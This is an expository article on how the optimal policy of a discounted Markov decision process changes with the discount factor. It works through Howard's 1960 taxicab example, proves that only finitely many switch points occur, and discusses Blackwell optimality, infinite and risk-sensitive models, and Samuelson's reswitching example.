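# How the optimal policy of a Markov decision process changes with the discount factor

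## Discounted decision processes and Howard's taxicab example of 1960

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in a system that changes partly by chance. At each step the decision maker sees the system's state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Dynamic programming, the family of methods for solving such models, has uses that include aircraft control, ship routing, inventory management and the timing of retirement (Sargent and Stachurski, *Dynamic Programming*, 2024).

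Most versions of the model include a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A decision maker with γ near 0 cares about little except the next reward, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. The optimal policy depends on γ. When the model has finitely many states and actions, as it does throughout unless the text says otherwise, one policy stays optimal over a whole interval of discount factors, and then another replaces it at a specific value of γ.

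The taxi driver's problem in Howard (1960) is small enough to work through the effect of the discount factor by hand. It appears in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, the book that introduced policy iteration, a method for solving Markov decision processes. The method grew out of work for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which wanted to know which customers should get its mail-order catalogues. Howard (2002), a recollection first printed in 1978, describes a model with about fifty states, one transition per season, and a reward equal to the profit on each transition less the cost of the catalogues. The best mailing policy gave up some immediate profit to have customers in a better state later, and the model predicted a gain of several million dollars a year. Sears kept the work confidential, so Howard used artificial examples in the book, including the taxi problem.

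### The driver's problem

The driver works in three towns, and the town he is in is the state. After each trip he can look for the next passenger by cruising the streets (action 1), driving to the nearest stand and queuing (action 2), or pulling over and waiting for a radio call (action 3). Town 2 has no radio service, so he has only the first two actions there. The town and the action together determine the probability that the next trip ends in each town, and the reward for each trip is its fare less expenses. Bricker's course slides, *MDP* (2001), reproduce the full data.

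| Town | Action | Chance the trip ends in town 1, 2, 3 | Reward for a trip to town 1, 2, 3 | Expected one-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, cruise | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10, 4, 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2, stand | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 | 8, 2, 4 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3, radio | 1/4, 1/8, 5/8 | 4, 6, 4 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 1, cruise | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 14, 0, 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 2, stand | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 | 8, 16, 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 1, cruise | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 10, 2, 8 | 7 |
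| 3 | 2, stand | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, radio | 3/4, 1/16, 3/16 | 4, 0, 8 | 4.5 |

The last column is the average of the three trip rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For cruising in town 1 it is 10/2 + 4/4 + 8/4 = 8. The rewards affect the choice of action only through this average, so the individual fares are no longer needed.

A policy assigns one action to each state. The notation (1,2,2) means cruising in town 1 and queuing at the stand in towns 2 and 3. With three actions in town 1, two in town 2 and three in town 3, the driver has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 policies to compare. Choosing actions at random or varying them over time would not improve on the best of these, because a finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that fixes one action for each state.

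### What the discount factor does

The driver never retires, so the undiscounted sum of his rewards grows without limit under all 18 policies and cannot be used to rank them. Discounting makes the sum finite. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, described discounting in terms of income, where one unit that arrives n days from now is worth γⁿ today.

Under this rule, a reward of 1 on every trip forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many trips ahead still matter. It is 2 trips at γ = 0.5, 6 at γ = 5/6 and 100 at γ = 0.99. It is also the average number of trips the driver would make if each trip had probability 1 − γ of being his last.

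Economists more often use an interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), or equivalently ρ = (1 − γ)/γ. A patient agent has a small ρ and a γ close to 1.

*What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) gives a simple example of an optimal policy that changes with the discount factor γ. An agent chooses once between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every later step. The first option is worth 1 and the second is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the agent should take the immediate reward if γ < 1/2 and wait if γ > 1/2. At γ = 1/2 the two options are equal. Howard's taxi driver also has to weigh immediate reward against later reward, but he has a choice to make in each of three towns, and his choice in one affects the value of his choices in the other two.

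### The value of a policy

The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent who starts there and follows the policy for ever. Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the values of the three towns. A driver who cruises everywhere, policy (1,1,1), earns 8 on average for a trip from town 1 and then finds himself in town 1, 2 or 3 with the probabilities in the table, one step later. So

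v₁ = 8 + γ(½v₁ + ¼v₂ + ¼v₃)
v₂ = 16 + γ(½v₁ + ½v₃)
v₃ = 7 + γ(¼v₁ + ¼v₂ + ½v₃)

These are three linear equations in three unknowns. In matrix form they read v = r + γPv, where r is the list of expected one-step rewards under the policy and P is the matrix whose rows are its transition probabilities. Collecting the terms in v gives

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r,

with I the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every γ below 1, and it equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …. The entry of Pⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that the driver is in town j after n trips from town i. The inverse therefore holds the discounted number of visits to each town from each starting point, and the value function is those visit counts multiplied by the rewards.

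At γ = 1/2 the equations for cruising everywhere give v₁ = 17.46, v₂ = 24.44 and v₃ = 16.32. The visit counts are easiest to see in Bricker's output for γ = 5/6 and the policy (2,2,2), in which the driver queues at the stand in every town. Starting from town 1, he makes 1.337 discounted visits to town 1, 4.186 to town 2 and 0.477 to town 3. The visits add up to 6, the effective horizon. Multiplying them by the one-step rewards 2.75, 15 and 4 and adding the products gives 68.37, the value of town 1.

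### Testing a change in one town

Comparing 18 value functions is easy, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Testing one change to a policy at a time avoids this.

Take a policy with value function v and a different action a for state s. Suppose the agent uses a once, in s, and then goes back to the old policy. The gain over never deviating is

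r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′. This one-step gain or loss is the reduced cost of the action, a name from linear programming. Here a positive number is a gain; authors who minimise costs, Bricker among them, flip the sign.

A single deviation is a modest thing to measure, but it settles what happens if the agent makes the change permanent. Let v′ be the value function of the new policy, P′ its transition matrix and r′ its rewards, and let g = r′ + γP′v − v be the list of one-step gains. Since v′ = r′ + γP′v′, subtracting v from both sides gives v′ − v = g + γP′(v′ − v), and hence

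v′ − v = (I − γP′)⁻¹g.

The inverse is a table of visit counts, none of them negative. If g is positive in the state where the agent changed the action and zero in the others, the new policy is at least as good from every starting state and strictly better from the changed one. If no action in any state has a positive gain, then g has no positive entry for any rival policy, even one that differs in every state, so no rival can do better from any starting state. Checking changes in single states is therefore enough to show that a policy is optimal.

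At γ = 1/2, a driver who cruises everywhere would gain 2.31 by queuing once at the stand in town 2. Under the new policy (1,2,1), a driver who starts in town 2 makes 20/11, or about 1.82, discounted visits there. The product 1.82 × 2.31 = 4.19 matches the rise in the value of town 2, from 24.44 to 28.64. The driver acts as before in the other two towns, but their values also rise by 0.84 each because he sometimes passes through town 2.

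Two policies are adjacent if they differ in exactly one state, as (1,1,1) and (1,2,1) do. Bricker's slides show a sequence of adjacent improvements at γ = 5/6 that starts from an arbitrary policy and takes the largest available gain at each step.

| Policy | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | Largest one-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,3) | 50.12 | 56.01 | 45.91 | 4.83, from the stand in town 2 |
| (1,2,3) | 61.40 | 77.89 | 55.62 | 9.25, from the stand in town 3 |
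| (1,2,2) | 67.68 | 81.74 | 69.36 | 0.52, from the stand in town 1 |
| (2,2,2) | 68.37 | 81.91 | 69.56 | none |

Every value rises at every step, and one change can increase the gain from another. In the first row, switching to the stand in town 3 would have gained 3.10. Once the driver has switched to the stand in town 2, the same change gains 9.25, because three quarters of the trips from the stand in town 3 end in town 2, where the value is now much higher. Howard's policy iteration uses the same test but simultaneously changes the action in every state that offers a gain.

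When no gain remains, the value function satisfies

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] for every state s,

which is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For each γ it has exactly one solution, the value function of the best policy. There may be several policies that reach it, and that happens when two actions tie in some state.

The Bellman equation also suggests a cruder method, value iteration, which the Sears study used. It starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Bricker's run at γ = 5/6 stops after nine rounds with values of 55.76, 69.30 and 56.95. Each is about 12.6 too low, but the policy is already correct because the errors are the same in all three towns. Transition probabilities add up to 1 for every action, so adding a constant to all the values adds the same amount to every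 alternative and doesn't change which one is best. The policy depends only on the differences between the towns' values, and these were right to two decimals.

### Where the driver's best policy changes

At γ = 0 only the next trip matters, so the driver should take the largest one-step reward in each town. These rewards are 8, 16 and 7, all from cruising, which gives the myopic policy (1,1,1). As γ rises, (1,1,1) stays optimal until the gain from switching to another action in some town reaches zero. For the stand in town 2, the value of γ at which this happens can be calculated exactly.

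Moving to the stand there costs 1 immediately (15 in place of 16) and alters where the next trip ends. From the table, the gain is

−1 + γ[(1/16 − 1/2)v₁ + (7/8)v₂ + (1/16 − 1/2)v₃] = −1 + (7/16)γD, with D = 2v₂ − v₁ − v₃.

The three equations for cruising everywhere give D without solving for each value separately. Twice the second equation is 2v₂ = 32 + γ(v₁ + v₃). The first and third add up to v₁ + v₃ = 15 + γ(¾v₁ + ½v₂ + ¾v₃). Subtracting,

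D = 17 + γ(¼v₁ − ½v₂ + ¼v₃) = 17 − (γ/4)D,

so D = 17/(1 + γ/4), and the gain is

−1 + 7.4375γ/(1 + γ/4).

In town 2, the advantage of the stand over cruising is −1 when γ = 0 and rises steadily with γ. It reaches zero when 7.4375γ = 1 + 0.25γ, which gives γ = 16/115, or about 0.139. This corresponds to an interest rate ρ of 99/16, about 619 per cent per trip. At that point, using the stand would still lose the driver 4.71 in town 1 and 2.41 in town 3, so the optimal choice changes only in town 2.

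The next two changes can be found the same way, each starting from the policy that has just become optimal. Under (1,2,1) the gain from the stand in town 3 is zero where 95γ² − 416γ + 192 = 0, and the only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.524. Under (1,2,2) the gain from the stand in town 1 is zero where 91γ² + 1632γ − 1344 = 0, at about 0.789. The optimal policy then stays the same for all larger γ below 1. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, found the same sequence, with changes at 0.14, 0.52 and 0.79, by a procedure that works downwards from very high interest rates.

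| Range of γ | Effective horizon, in trips | Best policy | Long-run share of trips that start in town 2 | Long-run average reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.139 | 1 to 1.16 | (1,1,1) | 0.20 | 9.20 |
| 0.139 to 0.524 | 1.16 to 2.10 | (1,2,1) | 0.67 | 12.50 |
| 0.524 to 0.789 | 2.10 to 4.74 | (1,2,2) | 0.79 | 13.15 |
| 0.789 to 1 | above 4.74 | (2,2,2) | 0.86 | 13.34 |

A switch point is a discount factor at which the set of optimal policies changes, and the taxi problem has three. At a switch point the old and new policies are both optimal. The gain g is zero there, so by the formula for v′ − v the two policies have equal value from every town. The driver's optimal value is therefore continuous in γ, but his behaviour jumps. Just below γ = 0.139 one trip in five starts in town 2, and just above it two in three do. An observer who saw only where the taxi spends its time might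 conclude that the driver's tastes had changed, when he had only become slightly more patient.

Town 2 is the most lucrative town, and in each town, waiting at the stand means earning less now for a better chance of being in town 2 next. In town 2, the stand costs 1 and raises that chance from 0 to 7/8. In both other towns it raises the chance from 1/4 to 3/4, at a cost of 3 in town 3 and 5.25 in town 1. As the discount factor rises, the optimal policy therefore switches to the stand first in town 2, then in town 3, and last in town 1.

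Hordijk and colleagues leave the radio call out of their version, but this does not change the optimal policy at any γ. Under the optimal policy's values, waiting for a radio call is worse than cruising by at least 3.75 in town 1 and at least 2.5 in town 3. Those amounts are the immediate losses, and the radio call also makes a trip to town 2 less likely, so raising γ does not make it the better choice.

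The boundaries between optimal policies depend on what the model counts as a time step. Howard's version counts every trip as one step, however long it takes. Bricker points this out and supplies his own waiting and driving times. When reward is measured per minute over the long run, (1,2,2) earns slightly more than (2,2,2), $0.3594 against $0.3583. The best policy for a very patient driver who counts trips is therefore not quite the best for one who counts minutes.

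The policy (2,2,2) is Blackwell optimal, which means that it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the taxi problem it is about 0.789, so a driver with an effective horizon of five trips already follows the same policy as an infinitely patient driver.

Howard's chapter on discounting has a section titled "The Sensitivity of the Optimal Policy to the Discount Factor". This sensitivity matters in practice because, as Smallwood (1966) observed in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, people who build such models often do not know the discount factor precisely. In the taxicab example, this uncertainty is harmless for almost all values of γ. For instance, anyone sure that γ lies between 0.8 and 0.99 can recommend (2,2,2) without a better estimate.

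Howard's taxicab problem has 18 policies, and the discount factors divide into four intervals, each with its own optimal policy. Having finitely many policies does not by itself limit how often the optimal policy changes. Two policies could in principle alternate as the optimal one infinitely often as γ approaches 1, and then there would be no discount factor above which the optimal policy stays the same. The taxicab example therefore leaves open whether every finite Markov decision process has finitely many such intervals.

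## Why the best policy changes only finitely often: the theorem from 1962 to 2026

The optimal policy of a finite Markov decision process changes at only finitely many discount factors, because the value of every policy in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it changes sign only finitely many times. This rules out a difference such as sin(1/(1 − γ)), which would change sign infinitely often as γ approached 1, so that neither policy stayed ahead.

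Feinberg and He (2026) state the theorem in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* as follows. Every finite MDP has exactly one finite list of points 0 = a₀ < a₁ < … < aₗ = 1 such that the set of optimal policies stays the same between neighbouring points and changes at each of the interior points a₁, …, aₗ₋₁, which are the switch points. The optimal value of each state is continuous in γ, and between neighbouring points it is a ratio of polynomials.

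### The proof

In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. When it works, its owner can run it fast, which earns 5 and breaks it with probability 1/2, or slowly, which earns 4 and never breaks it. When it is broken, the owner spends one step repairing it and earns nothing. The owner therefore has two policies.

Under the fast policy the values of the two states satisfy v₁ = 5 + γ(½v₁ + ½v₂) and v₂ = γv₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

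v₁ = 5/(1 − γ/2 − γ²/2) = 10/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)).

Under the slow policy v₁ = 4/(1 − γ). Both values are ratios of polynomials in γ, as are the values of every policy in every finite model. A policy's values solve the linear equations (I − γP)v = r, so Cramer's rule gives the value of each state as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is the determinant of I − γP, and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with r in place of that state's column. In a model with m states, each determinant is a sum of products of m entries, one from each column, and each entry contains γ at most to the first power. The denominator is therefore a polynomial of degree at most m, and the numerator has degree at most m − 1 because r does not contain γ. For γ below 1, I − γP has an inverse, so the denominator is never zero and the value is continuous in γ.

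Now take two policies and subtract their values in one state. For the machine, fast minus slow is

(2 − 4γ)/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)),

which is zero only at γ = 1/2. In general the difference of two ratios N₁/d₁ and N₂/d₂ is (N₁d₂ − N₂d₁)/(d₁d₂), and the numerator has degree at most 2m − 1. A polynomial of that degree either is zero everywhere or has at most 2m − 1 roots. Two policies therefore have the same value in a state at every discount factor, or they tie there at no more than 2m − 1 of them.

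There are finitely many states and policies. For each state and each pair of policies, we mark every γ between 0 and 1 at which the two policies have the same value in that state, leaving out pairs that tie there at every γ. This gives finitely many marks. Between two neighbouring marks, no policy can overtake another in any state, because the difference between their values is continuous in γ and would have to pass through zero, which would create another mark. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor between the marks is therefore optimal throughout that interval, so the set of optimal policies doesn't change there.

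At many of the marks, two policies tie but a third is better than both, and the optimal policy doesn't change there. If we delete every mark where the set of optimal policies stays the same, the remaining marks are the points a₁, …, aₗ₋₁ of the theorem.

The argument gives a very loose bound. The taxi driver's 18 policies form 153 pairs. Each pair can tie at up to five discount factors in each of the three states, so the bound is 2,295 ties, but only three discount factors are switch points.

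The proof leaves out pairs of policies that tie at every γ. Such pairs are common and arise, for example, when two actions have the same reward and the same transition probabilities. Feinberg and He give a finite test for them. Two policies have the same value function at every γ exactly when, from every starting state, their expected rewards agree at each of the first m steps. The rewards then agree at all later steps too, because each later vector of expected rewards is a fixed combination of the earlier ones. Feinberg and He also show that it is enough to compare the values and their first m − 1 derivatives at any single discount factor.

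### Blackwell's theorem is the last interval

Blackwell's theorem concerns the interval that ends at 1. Since there are finitely many switch points, the set of optimal policies stays the same after the last one, all the way to 1. Any policy in that set is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, which is what Blackwell optimal means, so every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy. For the machine, this is the slow policy, which is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards.

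Feinberg and He treat the full theorem as well known. They trace it to the proof of the fifth theorem in Blackwell's 1962 paper, so the argument about all the intervals is as old as the result about the last one. Smallwood studied the whole set of intervals in a 1966 paper and called them optimum policy regions. Later statements that Feinberg and He list include Linn Sennott's 1999 textbook on the control of queues, a handbook of Markov decision processes that Feinberg edited with Adam Shwartz, and a remark in a 2019 paper by Lewis and Paul.

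In a finite model, a Blackwell optimal policy also maximizes the long-run average reward per step, which involves no discounting. Multiplying a policy's value by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of its rewards, because the reward t steps ahead then has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ and these weights add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights spread more evenly over time and the weighted average approaches the long-run average. For the fast policy the weighted average is 10/(2 + γ), which tends to 10/3, and for the slow policy it is 4 at every γ. A Blackwell optimal policy has the largest weighted average for all γ near 1, so it also has the largest long-run average.

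A policy that maximises the long-run average reward need not be Blackwell optimal. If an agent can take or refuse a single payment of 1 today and earns nothing afterwards either way, both policies have a long-run average of zero. Both therefore maximise the average, but only taking the payment is Blackwell optimal.

### What happens at a switch point

A policy that is optimal on one side of a switch point is also optimal at the point itself. The difference between its value and any other policy's is continuous in γ and never negative on that side, so it cannot be negative at the point. The policies from both sides therefore have equal value in every state at the switch point, and the optimal value is continuous there. At γ = 1/2, the machine is worth 8 when working and 4 when broken under either policy.

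Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, distinguish two kinds of irregular point, their term for a switch point. At a break point, the set of optimal policies on the left differs from the set on the right. The two sets then have no policy in common, so staying optimal beyond a break point requires changing policy there. If some policy f were optimal on both sides, any other policy optimal on the left would tie with f over a whole interval. The two policies would then have the same value at every γ, so the other policy would be optimal on the right as well. The same argument works from right to left, so the two sets would be equal.

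At a touching point, some policy is optimal that is not optimal at any nearby discount factor. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a contract under which it pays 1 now, receives 4 on the next step and pays 4 on the step after that. The contract is worth −1 + 4γ − 4γ² = −(2γ − 1)², which is zero at γ = 1/2 and negative everywhere else. Declining is therefore optimal at every discount factor, and accepting is optimal only at 1/2. A discount factor can be both a break point and a touching point if one optimal policy replaces another there and a third policy is optimal at that point but not nearby.

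Touching points affect the Blackwell threshold, which Feinberg and He identify as the largest irregular point. In the contract example the threshold is 1/2, because at that discount factor accepting is optimal but not Blackwell optimal. Yet an agent who always declines never has a reason to change policy, however patient he becomes. A threshold well above 0 therefore does not prove that anyone has to change policy at the threshold.

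A discount factor γ is a switch point exactly when two policies that are optimal at γ have different values at some other discount factor. At least one of the two then stops being optimal as soon as γ moves. If all the policies that are optimal at γ have the same value at every discount factor, they stay tied nearby, and the policies that were strictly worse remain worse for small enough changes in γ. Feinberg and He's 2025 paper gives an algorithm that decides whether γ is a switch point in a number of arithmetic steps that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

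The optimal value is continuous at a break point, but its slope usually jumps. For the machine, the value of the working state rises at a rate of 12.8 per unit of γ just below 1/2, where the owner runs the machine fast, and at a rate of 16 just above. The slope can only jump upward, because the new policy is no better than the old one just below the break point and no worse just above it. The new policy's value must therefore be rising at least as fast as the old one's there.

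The slope also reflects how late the rewards arrive. The value is the sum of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. Differentiating it and multiplying by γ gives the same sum with each term multiplied by its delay t. Dividing that by the value gives the average delay of the discounted rewards, which bond traders call duration. At γ = 1/2 the average delay is 0.8 steps for the fast policy and 1 step for the slow one. As γ rises, and as long as the values are positive, each break point moves the agent to a policy with the same value at that γ and an average delay at least as long.

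In rare cases the optimal policy changes without a jump in the slope of the optimal value. For example, a contract that costs 1, then pays 6, costs 12 and pays 8 on successive steps is worth (2γ − 1)³, and declining it is worth 0. The contract is worth accepting exactly when γ is above 1/2. At 1/2 the slopes of both values are zero, so the graph of the optimal value has no corner there.

### A jump in behaviour and a small loss

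The optimal policy can change completely at a break point, while the optimal value can move only at a limited speed. Feinberg and He prove a bound on that speed. Write V(γ) for the optimal values of all states at γ, and take two discount factors γ < γ′. Then

largest change in any state's value ≤ (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ′) × largest absolute value in V(γ).

The proof starts with a single policy. Differentiating v = r + γPv with respect to γ gives v′ = Pv + γPv′, and hence

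v′ = (I − γP)⁻¹Pv.

The entries in each row of (I − γP)⁻¹P are non-negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so no state's value can change faster than 1/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute state value. Integrating this limit on the rate of change from γ to γ′ gives the bound for the policy. The optimal value is the value of a single policy on each interval and is continuous where intervals meet, so applying the bound on each interval and combining the results gives the same formula, however many switch points lie between γ and γ′.

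Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.51 can therefore change the optimal values by at most 0.01/0.49, or about 2 per cent, of the largest optimal value. The working machine reaches this limit, with its value rising from 8 to 8.163, because the slow policy earns the same amount on every step. From 0.99 to 0.991 the limit is 11 per cent, so a small change in γ can matter much more to a patient agent.

The bound also limits what an agent can lose by keeping an outdated policy. Suppose that f is optimal just below a switch point γ* and the agent still follows it at a slightly larger γ′. At γ* the value of f equals the optimal value. Between γ* and γ′ each of the two can move by no more than the bound, so the loss in any state is at most

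2(γ′ − γ*)/(1 − γ′) × largest absolute value in V(γ*).

If no reward is negative, half of this is enough, because the value of f cannot fall as γ rises. An owner with γ = 0.51 who still runs the machine fast could lose at most 0.16 by this calculation. The actual loss is 0.03, or 0.4 per cent of the machine's value. But the machine is broken a third of the time under the fast policy and never breaks under the slow one. Similarly, if the taxi driver kept cruising in town 2 at γ = 0.15, a little above the first switch point, he would lose only about half a per cent of that town's value.

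A jump in behaviour at a switch point is therefore weak evidence that the choice matters much to the agent. Near the switch he is nearly indifferent between the two policies, so a small error in the estimate of γ or in the rewards could change his choice. The loss from following the wrong policy grows as γ moves further from the switch. At γ = 0.99, running the machine fast gives up 16 per cent of its value.

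The formula compares γ′ − γ* with 1 − γ′, so a more patient agent must be closer to the switch for the bound to be useful. For a switch at 0.99 and an agent at 0.995, the bound on the loss is twice the largest value, which no loss could exceed anyway. The formula also covers only the rewards in the model. If breakdowns harm the owner's customers and the rewards leave this out, the formula does not bound how much the customers' situation changes at the switch.

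Since the choice of policy depends only on the differences between the states' values, Feinberg and He prove a second bound for these differences. It uses the Dobrushin coefficient δ, which measures how much the choice of state and action can affect where the system goes next. The coefficient is 0 if every state and action lead to the same distribution over next states, and 1 if two of them have no possible next state in common. For γ < γ′, the change V(γ′) − V(γ) can differ between two states by at most

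δ(γ′ − γ)/(1 − δγ′) × the spread of V(γ),

where the spread is the largest value minus the smallest. For the machine δ = 1/2. Its values grow without limit as γ approaches 1, but the gap between working and broken falls from 5 at γ = 0 to 4 at γ = 1/2 and then stays there. Whenever δ is below 1, the second bound remains useful for very patient agents, for whom the bound on the values themselves permits almost anything.

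The spread is never zero at a switch point. If all states have the same optimal value at some γ above 0, it doesn't matter where the agent goes next, so only the immediate reward counts, and the best immediate reward must be the same in every state. Collecting that reward on every step is optimal at any discount factor, and a policy that accepts less in some state does worse from that state at every discount factor. The set of optimal policies is then the same for all γ, which Feinberg and He prove as a corollary, so the model has no switch points.

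Computation is also harder near a switch point. Value iteration produces only optimal policies after a finite number of rounds, called the turnpike integer. Close to a switch point two policies are almost equally good, so the errors in the values have to become very small before they stop affecting the choice. Lewis and Paul proved that the turnpike integer stays bounded on any closed interval without a switch point. Near a switch point it can grow without limit. Feinberg and He give a shorter proof of the boundedness result and suggest that an analyst whose computation converges slowly could try a slightly different discount factor. They also show that the difficulty disappears for all small enough γ above 0, where the turnpike integer is at most the number of states.

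### Models with infinitely many policies

The step of the proof that adds up the ties needs a finite number of policies. A stopping problem with infinitely many states shows what happens without it. An agent who stops after t steps receives t/(t + 1) and nothing else, so the payment is 1/2 after one step, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three. Waiting one more step beyond t and then stopping is worth γ(t + 1)/(t + 2) from where he stands. This is more than t/(t + 1) exactly when

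γ > t(t + 2)/(t + 1)² = 1 − 1/(t + 1)².

This limit rises with t, so once waiting one more step is no longer worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile later, and the agent should stop. For γ between 0 and 3/4 it should stop after one step, between 3/4 and 8/9 after two, between 8/9 and 15/16 after three, and so on. With γ = 0.995 it waits 14 steps. The switch points accumulate at 1, so there is no last interval.

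There is no Blackwell optimal policy either. A policy that stops after t steps is no longer optimal once γ exceeds 1 − 1/(t + 1)², and a policy that never stops receives no reward. Any two stopping times still tie at only one discount factor between 0 and 1, so comparing pairs works as before, but there are now infinitely many pairs. If the game must end within T steps, the model is finite again and the theorem applies, with the last switch at γ = 1 − 1/T². For T = 100 that is 0.9999, so a finite model can have a last switch very close to 1.

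The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many actions, even with only a few states. Suppose an agent chooses a success probability a, any number from 0 to 1, and receives an immediate reward of −a²/2. With probability a, the agent receives 1 on the next step, and then the process ends. With discount factor γ, the value is γa − a²/2, which is largest at a = γ. The best action therefore increases continuously with γ, and no policy is optimal at two different discount factors.

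Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, recall that a policy optimal for the long-run average always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, a result they credit to Derman. With finitely many states and a compact set of actions, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, such a policy may not exist. A Blackwell optimal policy would also be optimal for the average, so a model with no average-optimal policy has no Blackwell optimal policy either. For models with infinitely many states, the only comparable fact Feinberg and He mention is that the optimal value is lower semicontinuous in γ under certain conditions. Roughly, this means the value can jump up but not down as γ moves away from a given point.

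### When the agent cares about risk

A model can also be finite and still fall outside the theorem because the agent maximises something other than the expected discounted sum. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study one such objective. If Z is the random discounted sum of rewards, the agent maximises

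(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)],

which for small θ is close to the mean of Z plus θ/2 times its variance. A negative θ describes an agent who dislikes variability, a positive one an agent who likes it, and θ = 0 stands for the ordinary expected value.

Discounting multiplies the rewards that remain after one step by γ, so the agent then faces the same problem with γθ in place of θ. After i steps the parameter is γⁱθ. The agent therefore becomes less sensitive to risk over time, and the best action in a state may depend on how long the process has been running. In general, an optimal policy is a sequence of rules, each fixing one action for each state, rather than a single such rule.

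Bäuerle and colleagues show that the sequence can always be chosen so that it eventually stops changing. For each γ there is a range of θ around zero in which one fixed rule is optimal, as in the ordinary problem. Because γⁱθ shrinks towards zero, the agent enters this range after finitely many steps and can use the same rule from then on. The result is decades old, but they could not verify some steps in the original proof and found that one inequality was false as stated, so they supply a new proof. With infinitely many states, however, the optimal policy may never stop changing.

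They also obtain a counterpart to the finite list of intervals for a rectangle of pairs (γ, θ), with γ between ε and 1 − ε for some small ε. A finite family of policies is enough for the whole rectangle, and each policy is best within the family on a closed region. The result requires that the range of θ with a fixed optimal rule does not shrink to nothing as γ varies, and the paper includes an example in which it does. The rectangle also has to stop short of γ = 1. As γ approaches 1, the attitude to risk fades more slowly, so the number of early steps that need their own rules grows without limit, and so does the number of policies in the family.

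The result proved near γ = 1 is therefore weaker than Blackwell's theorem. It requires that any two states share some possible next states, whatever the agent does in them, and that over several steps the probabilities of reaching each state are comparable from all starting points. Under these assumptions, if γ is close enough to 1, using the first rule in the optimal sequence forever maximises the risk-sensitive long-run average. That rule may still change with γ, and it need not be the rule the discounted policy eventually settles on.

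## Policies that become optimal twice, and how many switches there can be

In the taxi problem, each policy is optimal over a single range of discount factors, but the finiteness proof does not guarantee this in general. A policy can be optimal at low discount factors, worse than another policy at intermediate ones, and optimal again at high ones. Economists found the same pattern when comparing production methods at different interest rates, and they call it reswitching.

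### Samuelson's two techniques

Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, compared two ways of making one unit of a good. Technique A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the output appears. Technique B takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. With the earliest of these dates as step 0, A costs 7γ and B costs 2 + 6γ². The cost of B minus the cost of A is

2 − 7γ + 6γ² = (1 − 2γ)(2 − 3γ),

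which is zero at γ = 1/2 and γ = 2/3, negative between them and positive elsewhere. The corresponding interest rates are 100 and 50 per cent.

| γ | Interest rate | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 150% | 2.80 | 2.96 | A |
| 1/2 | 100% | 3.50 | 3.50 | tie |
| 0.6 | 67% | 4.20 | 4.16 | B |
| 2/3 | 50% | 4.67 | 4.67 | tie |
| 0.9 | 11% | 6.30 | 6.86 | A |

A very impatient producer chooses A because only the first step matters, and there A needs no labour while B needs 2 units. A very patient one also chooses A because its total is 7 units and B's is 8. In between, B is better because it leaves most of its labour to the last step. The same holds when production repeats. If each batch starts when the last one is finished, both discounted labour totals grow by the factor 1/(1 − γ³), so they are still equal at the same values of γ.

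An analyst who finds the same optimal policy at γ = 0.45 and γ = 0.7 cannot infer that it is optimal in between. The mistake would have little effect here, since B never reduces the cost by more than about 1 per cent.

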